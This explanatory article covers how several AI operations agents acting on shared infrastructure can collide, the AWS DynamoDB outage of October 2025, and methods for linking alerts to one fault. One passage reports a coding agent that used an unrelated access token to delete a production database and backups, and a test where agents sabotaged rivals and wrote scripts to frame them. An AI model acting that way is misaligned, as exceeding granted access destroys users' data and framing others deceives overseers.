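# Preventing conflicting changes when several AI agents operate the same infrastructure

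## Why agents that each act correctly can make an outage worse

An online shop or a bank's app usually consists of dozens or hundreds of smaller programs, called services, each running on many machines. One service checks passwords, another takes payments, and both may keep their data in the same database. Because the services call one another, a fault in one often shows up in the rest. Companies therefore run monitoring systems that collect measurements and log messages (together called telemetry) from every service, and keep engineers on call day and night.

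An alert is an automatic signal that a measured value has crossed a limit, such as a server's processor being more than 80% busy. An incident is a fault or disruption that engineers handle as one case, and it may produce many alerts. A major outage is an incident that affects many services, or a large share of a company's machines, at once. The on-call engineer's first aim is usually a mitigation, a change that ends or reduces the harm before anyone repairs the underlying fault. Restarting a program is a mitigation, and so is a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the software. Draining a machine, a cluster of machines or a whole zone of a data centre means moving traffic away from it.

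Conventional automation has long changed infrastructure by fixed rules, for example by adding servers when load passes a threshold. Operations agents, which are newer, are AI systems built on a language model that investigate incidents and may change live infrastructure. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes one that Google runs, called AI Operator. It is the first to respond to alerts. It runs several investigations in parallel, using logs and the state of dependent jobs, and then selects a mitigation. A human engineer must approve the mitigation for critical operations, but AI Operator acts alone in minor incidents. It then waits for a set period and, if the alert has not cleared, investigates again and makes a new plan. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an agent that compares telemetry with recent code changes and deployments and produces a mitigation plan,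 including instructions that another agent can carry out.

### From one fault to several agents

Logins, payments and data analysis may all depend on the same database, as *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (2024) points out, and each service has its own alerts, so a database failure can set off many of them. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Huawei Cloud. At 06:36 one morning, a storage service reported a full disk. Two minutes later, the database that relied on it raised two alerts because it could not save changes. An experienced engineer could work out from the order of events and the dependencies between services that the disk was the likely cause. But the storage alert was labelled "major" and the database alerts "critical", so anyone handling them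 in order of severity would have started with a symptom.

Real cascades are much larger. The same Huawei study examined one storm of 2,751 alerts over five hours, about 30% of which repeated a single warning of the lowest severity. *AlertGuardian* (2026) reports that at one unnamed company, more than 70% of systems fire at least 200 alerts a minute on average, many of them with no failure behind them. According to *A Topology-Aware, Memory-Centric Architecture that Separates Root-Cause Derivation from Root-Cause Explanation* (2026), the hard part of such an incident is telling which of the dozens of services in alarm caused it and which are only affected by it.

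A human team that receives forty alerts in a minute will normally talk, but agents that start automatically may have no information about one another. *Autonomous incident response*, part of AWS's documentation for its agent, explains that alarms and support tickets can start investigations without a human, and that the software opens a separate investigation for any incident it does not link to an existing one. A single database failure can therefore start three investigations if it shows up in monitoring as a login problem, a payment problem and a slow report. If the investigating agents can also make changes, all three may change the same database.

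### Four kinds of conflict

In each of the conflicts below, every agent acts reasonably on what it has read. The examples are invented.

The simplest case is a duplicated change. For example, an agent investigating failed logins and another investigating failed payments both trace the trouble to the same database, and each restarts it. The second restart interrupts the recovery from the first, so customers have to wait through it again. The harm a duplicate does depends on the kind of change. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes writes that set a value outright from writes that build on the existing value. If two agents each set a service to ten servers, it ends up with ten, but if each agent adds five servers, the service gains ten.

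Agents can also make opposing changes. A performance agent might add ten servers to a slow checkout service. A cost agent then sees that the new servers are almost idle, because they are still starting up, and removes them. The service is still slow, so the performance agent adds servers again, and the loop can continue for as long as both agents run. Joe Vaccaro, a Cisco executive, describes a similar scenario in *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), in which a performance agent, a cost agent and a traffic-routing agent bring down a database within two minutes. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Vaccaro gives no figures for his claim that organisations already run dozens of such agents side by side. But he identifies a real difficulty, which is that an agent often cannot tell whether another agent's change was deliberate or a mistake. Its job includes reversing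 mistakes, but if it reverses a deliberate change, the two agents start undoing each other's work.

A stale read is a value that an agent still relies on after another party has changed it. For example, an agent reads that version 41 of a service is running and takes three minutes to conclude that version 40 should replace it. Meanwhile, another agent installs a repaired version 42, which the rollback then removes. Neither agent misread anything, and the rollback would have been right before version 42 was installed.

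The last kind consists of changes that are safe individually but unsafe together. For example, three zones share a service's traffic equally, and any two of them can carry all of it. One agent drains the north zone because of a network fault while another drains the south zone because of failing disks, and the remaining zone receives three times its usual load. A rule that only one agent may change a given zone at a time would have allowed both drains, because the agents touched different zones. The risk of a change also depends on the state of the system, which another agent's drain can alter. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that a drain may carry little risk under normal conditions and a high risk at a regional peak, and Google Cloud says that rollbacks are generally safe but not in every state of the system.

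These kinds of conflict overlap. The cost agent above would probably have left the new servers alone had it known why they were there, and an agent that repeats a restart is often acting on outdated information too. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Giving the whole incident to one agent prevents most duplicate actions, but it doesn't stop the mitigations for two unrelated incidents from competing for the same spare capacity.

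### Why language models widen the danger

Conventional automation can also conflict in this way, as it did in the AWS outage of October 2025, which the next section covers. Agents that use language models take longer between reading data and making a change based on it, and they read a wider range of data.

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's environment can change while the agent reasons. An agent reads the state of its environment, reasons, and then writes. The reasoning lasts seconds to minutes, while a simple tool call finishes in milliseconds, so other agents can change the environment several times before the first agent writes. The first agent cannot notice these changes while it reasons because, as Lyu and colleagues explain, a value it has read stays the same in its working text until it reads the value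 again or receives a message about the change.

In a demonstration by AWS, its agent took about four minutes to get from an alarm to a diagnosis, and Google allows roughly two minutes for agents that only add context to an alert. These times are short by human standards, but long enough that a value read at the start may have changed by the end. Requiring human approval guards against bad judgement, but the added wait can make it more likely that the agent acts on an outdated value, unless something checks the facts again after the approval.

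Language-model agents add to the problem by reading so widely. A fixed rule for adding servers may depend on one measurement, but Lyu and colleagues observe that these agents list whole sections of a cluster and fetch whatever surrounds the item of interest. An agent's plan may therefore rest on many values, any of which can change.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that an agent reads n values, that other parties change each value r times an hour on average, independently and at random, and that t hours pass between reading and writing. The chance that at least one value has changed by the time the agent writes is

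1 − e^(−nrt).

If each value changes once an hour on average, a rule that reads one value and acts within ten milliseconds has about a 1 in 360,000 chance of acting on an outdated value. An agent that reads one value and takes four minutes to act has about a 6% chance. If the agent reads twenty values instead, the chance that at least one of them is outdated rises to about 74%.

The assumptions are crude. Changes bunch together during an outage, when several parties are trying to fix things, so the true risk is higher then. But most changes to what an agent has read, such as a new line in a log file it happened to scan, do not affect its plan. The 74% is therefore the chance that something the agent read is outdated, and the chance of a wrong action is lower, perhaps much lower. A safeguard that stopped an agent whenever anything it had read changed would stop it most of the time.

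### How far the evidence reaches

The position paper argues more broadly that many failures researchers attribute to poor "coordination" or "communication" between agents are concurrency problems, which have long been studied in programs that read and write shared data at the same time. In one of its examples, an agent writes code that calls a function by name while a second agent renames the function. Each completes its own task correctly, but the program breaks. A database engineer would call this a stale read, though it looks like a failure to communicate. In another example, two agents start from the same copy of a file and change different parts of it, and whichever saves last erases the other's work. Database engineers call this a lost update. Something similar could happen to a configuration file during an incident if one agent corrected an address while another lengthened a timeout.

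The relabelling matters because databases have had remedies for such problems for decades. These remedies are designed to make simultaneous work serializable, which means that it has the same result as if the agents had run one after another in some order. If the two agents had edited the file in turn, in either order, both edits would have survived, provided that each agent read the file at the start of its turn. Taking turns would keep the two drains from overloading the last zone only if each agent checked the spare capacity before acting.

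The frequency of such collisions is much less certain. Yang and colleagues cite an audit in which misalignment between agents made up 36.9% of failures, and they attribute that misalignment to stale reads and inconsistent state. The audit did not count stale reads, so this is their interpretation of a broad category. By contrast, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) argues that failure taxonomies of this kind record problems such as repeated steps and actions that do not match the agent's reasoning, and that they largely omit concurrency failures because current benchmarks hardly test agents that compete for shared state. If that is right, the 36.9% figure is little evidence that stale reads are either common or rare.

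Most of the position paper's other evidence comes from coding and benchmark tasks. The most telling result is from CAID, a coding system that scored 63.3% when each agent worked in its own copy of the files and 55.5% when the agents shared a workspace. A single agent scored 57.2%, slightly better than the agents sharing a workspace. Sharing an environment probably hurts performance in operations too, but separate copies are not a remedy there, because nobody can give each agent its own copy of a live production database and merge the copies afterwards. The paper acknowledges that it discusses the trade-offs between correctness, speed and cost only qualitatively and leaves testing on real workloads to later work. There is less direct evidence from infrastructure, but Lyu and colleagues recorded two agents on a live cluster that both reported success and together left a faulty software version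 in place.

### Agents that share a goal

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by the agents' objectives. Conflict arises between agents with different goals, and collusion is unwanted cooperation, as between competing sellers. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a clear objective but fail to align their behaviour to reach it. According to the paper, this is most likely when a single owner deploys several agents on a joint task. A company's operations agents fit that description well, though not perfectly, because a cost agent and a performance agent have partly different objectives even when they serve one employer. The definition strictly requires identical preferences, but Hammond and colleagues allow that miscoordination also occurs where interests mostly coincide.

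Every agent already has the goal of restoring the service, so strengthening that goal would not prevent a second restart. Changing the agents' incentives would be the remedy if they had different goals.

It is less clear whether more capable models will solve the problem on their own. Hammond and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect less miscoordination as systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but they still see a near-term risk, especially where decisions are urgent or communication takes a lot of time or resources. Yang and colleagues dispute that kind of optimism, arguing that conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. These views can both be partly right. An agent with a better model may check who else is working on the incident, or reread a value just before changing it. But it still cannot detect a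 change made between that read and its own write, or consult an agent it has not detected. Handling these cases requires something outside the individual agent.

Companies can protect against conflicting changes in three ways. They can recognise linked incidents, which are incidents judged to come from the same underlying fault, and give them to one agent so that fewer agents act. They can also control simultaneous changes, using tools such as leases and action gates. A lease gives its holder the exclusive right to change a resource, and it expires unless the holder renews it. An action gate is a service that every proposed change must pass through and that can refuse changes. If an outage is too large for companies to rely on either method, they can order a suspension, a temporary block on some or all automated changes. They must then decide what to do about in-flight actions, the changes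 that have begun but not finished.

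## How automated systems collided in the AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a widely used AWS database became unreachable across the company's Northern Virginia region, and AWS took more than 14 hours to get everything working again. The outage is an unusually well-documented case of automated systems interfering with one another's changes to live infrastructure. These systems were conventional automation, not AI agents, so the outage is not evidence of how language models behave.

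AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence of events, in places to the minute. Craig Howard, who works on DynamoDB, added detail in a talk at the company's re:Invent conference later that year. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides an automatically generated transcript of the talk. The transcript may contain errors, but an independent commentary, Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), agrees with it on the main points. All times below are Pacific.

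### Three copies of one program

The database, DynamoDB, serves outside customers and many of AWS's own services. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB's name in each region points to hundreds of load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. Capacity and demand shift constantly, so AWS uses software to keep the addresses up to date.

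Two programs divide this work. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan that lists which of them should receive traffic and in what proportions. The DNS Enactor applies the latest plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors, each in a different zone of the region, so that updates continue if a zone fails. All three work independently and try to apply the same plans.

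The designers had built in safeguards against collisions. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through DynamoDB's endpoints, the names customers use to reach the database. To update an endpoint, it must hold that endpoint's lock, a short-lived record that names the one Enactor allowed to make changes. An Enactor that fails to get the lock waits and tries again. Each update is also a transaction, so either all of its changes take effect or none do. After finishing a plan, the Enactor deletes much older plans so that the records don't pile up.

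### How the address disappeared

When several programs compete for a lock, each should fail to get it about equally often. That night, one Enactor failed several times in a row and fell far behind the others while it waited. Howard used made-up plan numbers to explain what happened next.

Suppose the slow Enactor had checked that plan 110 was newer than the plan in force and had started to apply it. While it waited, the Planner produced dozens more plans, and another Enactor applied plan 145 to every endpoint and began its clean-up. The slow Enactor then obtained the lock for the main regional endpoint and replaced plan 145 with plan 110. Its check had been correct when it ran, but the Enactor did not repeat it. The clean-up then deleted plan 110 because it was far older than plan 145, even though 110 was now the live plan. Programs that looked up DynamoDB's name received an empty list of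 addresses rather than an error message.

The Enactors apply new plans all the time, so the next one should have restored the addresses and kept the outage short, but a rollback feature prevented this. Whenever an Enactor switched to a new plan, it also had to save a pointer to the old plan in the same transaction, so that engineers could return to it. Because the old plan no longer existed, the Enactor could not save the pointer, and the whole transaction failed. No Enactor could install any plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

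Surfing Complexity points out that the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback feature were all meant to improve reliability. Howard's team considered simultaneous updates safe and had added the locks mainly to make the system easier to reason about, but the slow Enactor's information became so old because it was waiting for a lock.

The slow Enactor relied on a stale read. The result was not serializable, because the database would have kept its addresses if the two Enactors had run one after the other, in either order. If the slow Enactor had run first, plan 145 would have replaced plan 110 before the clean-up began, and if it had run last, its check would have rejected plan 110. The lock let only one Enactor at a time write to an endpoint, but it did not ensure that the Enactor's earlier read was still current. That would have required a version check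 at the moment of writing.

An Enactor normally finishes quickly, so this race required an unusual delay. An operations agent that checked once at the start, as the Enactors did, would routinely run this risk because its reasoning alone can take minutes.

### Fifty minutes to a diagnosis

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 PM. Hundreds of alarms went off for the responsible team alone, and the engineers took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly at the cause. Plans and records had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed the work further. By 12:38 AM the engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records.

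Many of the engineers' repair tools then failed because they relied on a working Enactor. By 1:15 AM the engineers had some essential tools running again, and at 2:25 AM they restored the addresses. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as their computers discarded the empty answers they had stored.

### Recovery brought new conflicts

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers (called instances), took much longer to recover. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical machine that EC2 runs on and must check the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired across the region while the database was unreachable. Existing instances kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

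When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases, but there were so many machines that attempts timed out before it could complete them. Each failed attempt added another to the queue. As a hypothetical example, if the manager could process 100 attempts a minute and each attempt expired after five minutes, only the first 500 of 10,000 waiting attempts could succeed. The rest would expire and rejoin the queue. If the manager also spent time on expired attempts, it might make no progress. AWS calls this state congestive collapse, and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 AM, after trying several other remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's hosts, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM, every machine had a lease again.

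EC2's problems show the risk of relying on leases to prevent conflicts between agents during a major outage. A lease system can fail along with the database it depends on, and it may be overloaded if it has to renew every lease at once.

The next bottleneck was the program that sends network settings to new instances. From 6:21 AM, a large backlog delayed these settings, so instances started without a working network connection. The software that checks the health of AWS's Network Load Balancers brought new instances into service before their settings had arrived. In some cases, the checks then failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The software removed this capacity from DNS and restored it when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole zones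 out of service for some load balancers. Customers' connections failed where the remaining zones could not carry the traffic.

Automatic repairs also disrupted two other services. From 7:04 AM, the failing health checks caused automation to shut down instances used internally by Lambda, a service for running short programs, while EC2 was having trouble supplying new ones. In Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, the outage had left some servers with expired credentials, and automation tried to replace those servers. The replacements could not start, and Redshift rejected queries to a cluster while a replacement was pending.

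The Enactors had collided over a single record. Here, each program worked on its own service, and they conflicted through what the services shared. Replacing a server that may be faulty is sensible when a new one is available within minutes, but much less sensible when it may take hours. A lock on each server would not have helped, just as it would not have helped with the two drains in the previous section.

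### What engineers switched off

Engineers limited customers' requests to EC2 and some of the work sent to Lambda. These limits reduced demand but left the automation running. In three other cases, engineers suspended automation.

| Automation | Stopped | Started again |
|---|---|---|
| DNS Planner and Enactors, in all regions | By 5:38 AM, 20 October | Worldwide by 28 October |
| Redshift server replacements | 6:45 AM, 20 October | Backlog began to clear at 2:46 PM the same day |
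| Automatic failover of Network Load Balancers | 9:36 AM, 20 October | 2:09 PM the same day |

The suspension of automatic failover is the clearest evidence that switching automation off can help mitigate an outage. Monitoring detected the health-check problem at 6:52 AM, almost an hour and a half after the first connection errors, and engineers disabled the failover 2 hours and 44 minutes later, at 9:36 AM. Healthy capacity then returned to service. AWS credits this step with ending the connection errors, although elsewhere in its summary it dates some errors as late as 2:09 PM. The recovery of the service that issues temporary login credentials also suggests that the suspension helped. Its errors had risen again at 8:31 AM because of the health checks, and it was back to normal by 9:59 AM, 23 minutes after the suspension.

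For the four and a half hours that automatic failover was off, the load balancers would not have moved traffic away from a zone that had really failed. Engineers turned it back on 19 minutes after EC2 had fully recovered, when the cause of the false health-check failures was gone. AWS also promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover.

A suspension does little for actions already in progress, as the Redshift failures show. AWS's engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing, but clusters already waiting for a new server stayed unavailable. The backlog began to clear eight hours later, once replacement servers could start, and operators restored the last clusters at 4:05 AM on 21 October.

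DynamoDB's addresses had been back for three hours when the engineers suspended the DNS automation in every region. They knew that a race had caused the outage but not exactly how it worked, and every region ran the same software. The suspension kept the race from happening in other regions, though some may have remained exposed for almost six hours. According to Howard, the team could freeze the system because existing addresses keep working when no new DNS plans arrive. The freeze limited the team's ability to add capacity, but DynamoDB's capacity is planned weeks or months ahead and does not depend on emergency additions.

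According to Howard's later account, in Kazuya's transcript, the AWS team had fixed the race and validated the fix by 22 October, installed it in one region by 24 October, and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October. AWS's summary came out earlier, three days after the outage, and lists the fix as future work, which is why InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* reports that AWS had not yet dealt with the race.

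Howard said a test might run a million times without producing the timing that caused the failure, so the team instead built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets software examine every state the system can reach. The original design did not contain the race, which later changes to the code had introduced. Engineers then used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to compare the model with the code that had been running that night, and repeated the comparison after the fix. Q's results needed checking because some of the differences it found were only simplifications in the model, and in the logs it had picked out an effect of the failure that came more than a minute after the outage began.

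Howard also observed that most new plans dealt with routine capacity and traffic changes that could have waited hours, and that the race would never have surfaced with fewer plans. His team considered a slow path for routine changes and a fast one for emergencies, but a path that engineers use only in emergencies may not work when they need it.

### No documented collision between AI agents

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public record of language-model agents causing an outage by making conflicting changes to a company's live infrastructure. The detailed accounts of such collisions are hypothetical and tend to come from vendors. In *Multiple AI agents, one infrastructure, zero coordination*, Quali, which sells a product for preventing these collisions, describes five agents that disrupt a company's systems within nine minutes. A cost agent removes three servers, a capacity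 agent adds four, and the other agents react to the results. Quali gives no source for its claim that such incidents take three to five times as long to resolve, and it concedes in a heading that this has happened before, "Just Not With AI". The Cisco executive writing in SiliconANGLE cites three real outages, at AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare, but all involved conventional automation.

Reports from 2026 do blame single AI agents for damage. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a coding agent at the car-rental software company PocketOS that ran into a credential problem in a test environment on 24 April. The agent tried to fix the problem by using an access token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume, and the deletion destroyed the company's production database and its backups. The account comes from the company's founder, who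 was still working to restore service 30 hours later. The agent used access its task did not call for, but no second agent was involved.

Some later outages at Amazon have been linked to AI tools. Amazon disputes AI's role in them, and none of the accounts involves agents interfering with each other. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report in which anonymous employees blamed a December 2025 interruption on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon's *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026) attributes the interruption to a person's mistake in setting access permissions, which could have caused the same problem with any tool. It adds that only a cost-reporting service in one of Amazon's 39 regions was affected, and that no customers contacted the company about it. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site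 had several serious outages in a week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* cites internal documents that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon maintained that only one incident involved AI tools directly and that AI-written code had not caused it.

Agents have also collided outside production systems, as in the cluster experiment by Lyu and colleagues. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic put three groups of agents on one virtual machine and told each to convert a system to a different programming language. The agents began to sabotage one another. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, they cut off rivals' access to computing resources and wrote scripts to frame them for errors, though some worked out that their rivals were only following different instructions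 and found ways to settle the dispute. Because the test deliberately gave the agents incompatible goals, it is weak evidence about a company's operations agents, which mostly work toward the same outcome.

The best measurements come from software development. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges of code changes that AI agents had proposed on a public code-hosting site. Changes from different instances of the same agent conflicted in 19.8% of cases. About 42% of all conflict signals were structural, for example when one agent edited a file that another had deleted. The agents were working on real projects without knowing about one another, so it is plausible that operations agents would collide too. But the figure does not apply directly to infrastructure, because the tools that merge code detect overlapping edits and hold them back, whereas a live database will usually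 accept a second restart.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that collisions do not happen. AWS commits to publishing a summary only for failures with broad and significant customer impact, and two agents restarting the same database would rarely cause one. Each agent would log a reasonable action that succeeded, so an engineer might record a slow recovery without noticing the collision.

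## Recognising that separate alerts come from one fault

Software that looks for linked incidents usually compares alerts two at a time and decides whether each pair comes from the same fault. It then groups the linked alerts so that people or operations agents can handle each group as a single case.

Comparing every pair among n alerts takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Ten alerts require 45, and a storm of 2,751 alerts, like the one at Huawei Cloud, requires almost 3.8 million. A practical system therefore needs a fast way to discard most pairs before it examines the rest.

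Researchers use the words "alert" and "incident" loosely. Ghosh, Grover and colleagues report in *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) that monitoring software created 97.7% of the incident records for five large Microsoft products in 2022. Many of these "incidents" are therefore closer to single alerts.

### What counts as the same fault

Microsoft's on-call engineers record links by hand, and Ghosh and colleagues describe three types. Duplicate links join reports of the same failure, such as when two monitors detect a problem at the same endpoint. Related links join different symptoms of a common fault, such as overloaded processors and routing problems in one region. Responsible links join a failure to another that it caused.

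A single fault can set off a long chain of incidents. *Identifying Linked Incidents in Large-Scale Online Service Systems* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a cooling failure in a data centre that led directly to more than 1,450 other incidents at Microsoft. In one chain, the software that reports temperatures became overloaded, database accounts could not log in, and a web service slowed down. An engineer who saw only the slow web service would have had little reason to suspect the cooling.

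Saying that two alerts share a cause is a stronger claim than saying they are correlated. *GALA* (2026), which describes AI agents that diagnose faults, defines a root cause as the specific failure whose repair resolves the incident, so two alerts share a cause if one repair would clear both. They are correlated if they tend to appear together, which is much easier to measure. *AlertGuardian* mentions a machine whose scheduled restarts set off a burst of alerts every night. If a disk elsewhere fails at the same hour, its alert will coincide with the burst, but repairing the disk will not stop the restarts.

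The repair test also has limits. In the AWS outage, EC2 continued to have problems for hours after engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses. The two failures had one origin but needed separate repairs, so an engineer could reasonably count them as one incident or two.

The links that engineers record between incidents do not always mean a shared cause. According to Chen and colleagues, a link at Microsoft may also show that an old problem has come back. Software trained on such links may learn to recognise incidents that look alike, which can still have separate causes.

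### The signals

Alerts from one fault usually arrive close together. *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* presents COLA, which compares alerts only if they come from the same region and fall in the same ten-minute window. The windows overlap by half so that a boundary is less likely to split a burst of alerts. Microsoft's DiLink, built by Ghosh and colleagues, looks back four hours because 90% of the pairs that engineers had linked were within four hours of each other. Neither system would have compared the start of the AWS outage, at 11:48 PM, with the health-check problem that monitoring detected about seven hours later, at 6:52 AM.

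A second signal is how close the services are in the dependency graph, a map of which services rely on which. Faults spread along these connections, so alerts from neighbouring services are more likely to have a common cause than alerts from unconnected ones. Systems often measure the distance in hops, the number of steps along the graph between two services. The signal is weaker around a service that nearly every other service uses, such as login, because unrelated services that both use it are at most two hops apart.

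Comparing the wording of two alerts helps when both name the same region, machine or product, but it can mislead. Two "disk full" alerts may concern unrelated disks, and clearly related alerts may have no words in common. *Graph-based Incident Aggregation for Large-Scale Online Service Systems* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites two such related alerts at Huawei Cloud, "Traffic drops sharply in vRouter" and "OS network ping abnormal".

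A shared recent change can connect services that never call each other. If five services received the same configuration file at noon and all raised alerts at 12:03, the file is an obvious possible cause. In an example from *Groot* (2021), an online shop's checkout slowed down because of new code in a service it relied on. Yet none of the linking systems COLA, DiLink, LiDAR and GRLIA takes a list of recent deployments as input. Such a list would have to be used carefully, because at a company that changes its software hundreds of times a day, almost every alert comes soon after some change.

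The last signal is how often alerts have appeared together in the past. COLA calculates how often one alert appears in a window given that another does. Suppose that, over 1,000 windows, alert A appears in 10, alert B in 20, and both together in 8. B then accompanies A 80% of the time. But a routine reminder that fires in every window accompanies A 100% of the time, even though the two are unrelated. COLA removes such noise by dividing the number of windows that contain both alerts by the number that contain either. The result is 8/22, or 36%, for A and B, and only 10/1,000, or 1%, for A and the reminder. *AlertGuardian* deals with the same problem by adding an artificial alert that fires every minute. Real alerts that keep appearing alongside it are probably noise.

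Alert history is least useful for rare alerts, which often accompany the most serious failures. The COLA paper gives the example of a storage server whose solid-state drive had too little voltage. The fault eventually reduced successful connections to a database, but the alerts about the storage cluster and the database were too rare for reliable statistics, and their titles had little in common with those of the other alerts.

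### From signals to a decision

The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted average. LiDAR, the system that Chen and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives each pair of incidents the score

s = α × s(component) + (1 − α) × s(text),

where s(component) measures how close the affected parts of the system are and s(text) how similar the descriptions are. LiDAR links the pair if s exceeds a threshold. Suppose that α is 0.5 and the threshold 0.55. A network failure and a storage timeout with a text score of 0.3 and a component score of 0.9 average 0.6, so LiDAR links them. Two "disk full" alerts from unrelated services might score 0.9 for text and 0.1 for component, which averages 0.5, and they stay apart.

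COLA subtracts a penalty for distance instead:

score = (higher of the two co-occurrence rates) − 3.5 × (distance between the alerts, scaled from 0 to 1).

COLA links the pair if the score is positive. The distance comes from a learned map of services and past failures. For alerts A and B above, the higher rate is 0.8, so COLA links them at a distance of 0.2, where the score is 0.1, but not at 0.25, where it is −0.075. The penalty for distance is so heavy that even two alerts that have always appeared together are linked only if their distance is below about 0.29.

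GRLIA, the Huawei system described by Chen and colleagues, multiplies a score for how often two alerts have occurred together by a factor for the distance between them. The factor is 1 up to five hops and falls to one half at six. GRLIA links two alerts only if the product is at least 0.7, so it never directly links alerts six or more hops apart, however often they have occurred together. If the two scores were combined in a weighted average instead, a high score on one could make up for a low score on the other.

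Every threshold involves a trade-off. A higher one prevents some wrong links but misses more of the true ones.

### Measuring accuracy

Pairwise precision is the share of the links a system makes that are correct. Pairwise recall is the share of the true links that the system finds. If TP is the number of correct links, FP the number of wrong links and FN the number of missed links, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

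Suppose ten alerts come from two faults, seven from one and three from the other. The seven alerts make 21 true pairs and the three make 3, so 24 of the 45 possible pairs are true. A system that merges all ten alerts finds every true pair, so its recall is 100%, but only 24 of its 45 pairs are correct, a precision of 53%. Another system keeps the two faults apart but splits the seven alerts into a group of four and a group of three. Its groups contain 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 pairs, all of them correct, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 12/24, or 50%.

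Most studies combine the two measures into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 1 for a perfect result. Merging everything scores 0.70 and splitting the seven alerts scores 0.67, so opposite mistakes get nearly the same F1 score. The GRLIA paper instead uses normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures how much an alert's group reveals about its fault. With the paper's formula, merging all ten alerts scores 0, because a single group reveals nothing, while the split scores about 0.72. A company choosing between these two systems would therefore pick the one that merges if it used F1 and the one that splits if it used NMI. The choice of measure matters because the two mistakes have different consequences once agents act on the groups.

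Pairwise scores also give large faults a lot of weight. A system that linked all seven alerts from the larger fault but none of the three from the smaller one would still have a recall of 21/24, or 88%. During a major outage, the main fault can produce so many pairs that mistakes about a smaller, independent fault barely affect the score.

Vendors and researchers sometimes report alert reduction, which does not measure accuracy. *AlertGuardian* reports a 94.8% reduction, which mostly reflects how much noise its filter removes. In the ten-alert example, correctly grouping the alerts into two cases gives an 80% reduction, while wrongly merging them all into one would give 90%.

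### How one wrong link merges two faults

Combining pairs of alerts into groups can turn a small error into a large one. The easiest way to form groups is to follow chains of links, so that if A links to B and B links to C, all three belong together. Suppose a system finds all 24 true pairs in the ten-alert example but also wrongly links one alert from the first fault to one from the second. Its pairwise precision is 24/25, or 96%. But that wrong link puts all ten alerts in one group, and precision falls to 53%.

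The system is more likely to wrongly link alerts from different faults as outages grow. If one fault produces 7 alerts and another produces 3, there are 21 pairs with one alert from each. If the system wrongly links 3% of such pairs, independently of one another, there is a 47% chance of at least one wrong link, which is enough to merge the two groups of alerts. If the faults produce 70 and 30 alerts, there are 2,100 such pairs, and even an error rate of 0.1% gives an 88% chance of a merge. These figures are only a rough guide, because one noisy alert may link to many others, so real errors are not independent.

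GRLIA is vulnerable to this problem because it compares a new alert with every member of a group and keeps the highest score, so one close match is enough for the alert to join. Chen and colleagues warn that trivial alerts such as "Virtual machine is in abnormal state" appear constantly at Huawei Cloud and can connect unrelated groups.

A stricter rule would admit an alert only if it resembled most of the group, but that would break up chains of alerts that do come from one fault. The failed cooling system and the slow web service were several steps apart and may have looked unrelated when compared directly. As a compromise, when GRLIA learns from past failures, Chen and colleagues look for communities, which are parts of the graph with many strong connections inside and few to the outside. This makes a single weak link less likely to join alerts from two faults.

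Published comparisons do not test grouping systems and pairwise systems on equal terms. The COLA paper compares systems that produce groups of alerts with systems that only judge pairs, and it converts every group into all its possible pairs. The paper acknowledges that this multiplies the grouping systems' wrong links. A fairer test for operations agents would also have formed groups from the pairwise systems' output, because an agent has to take on a whole group.

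### Results from 2020 to 2024

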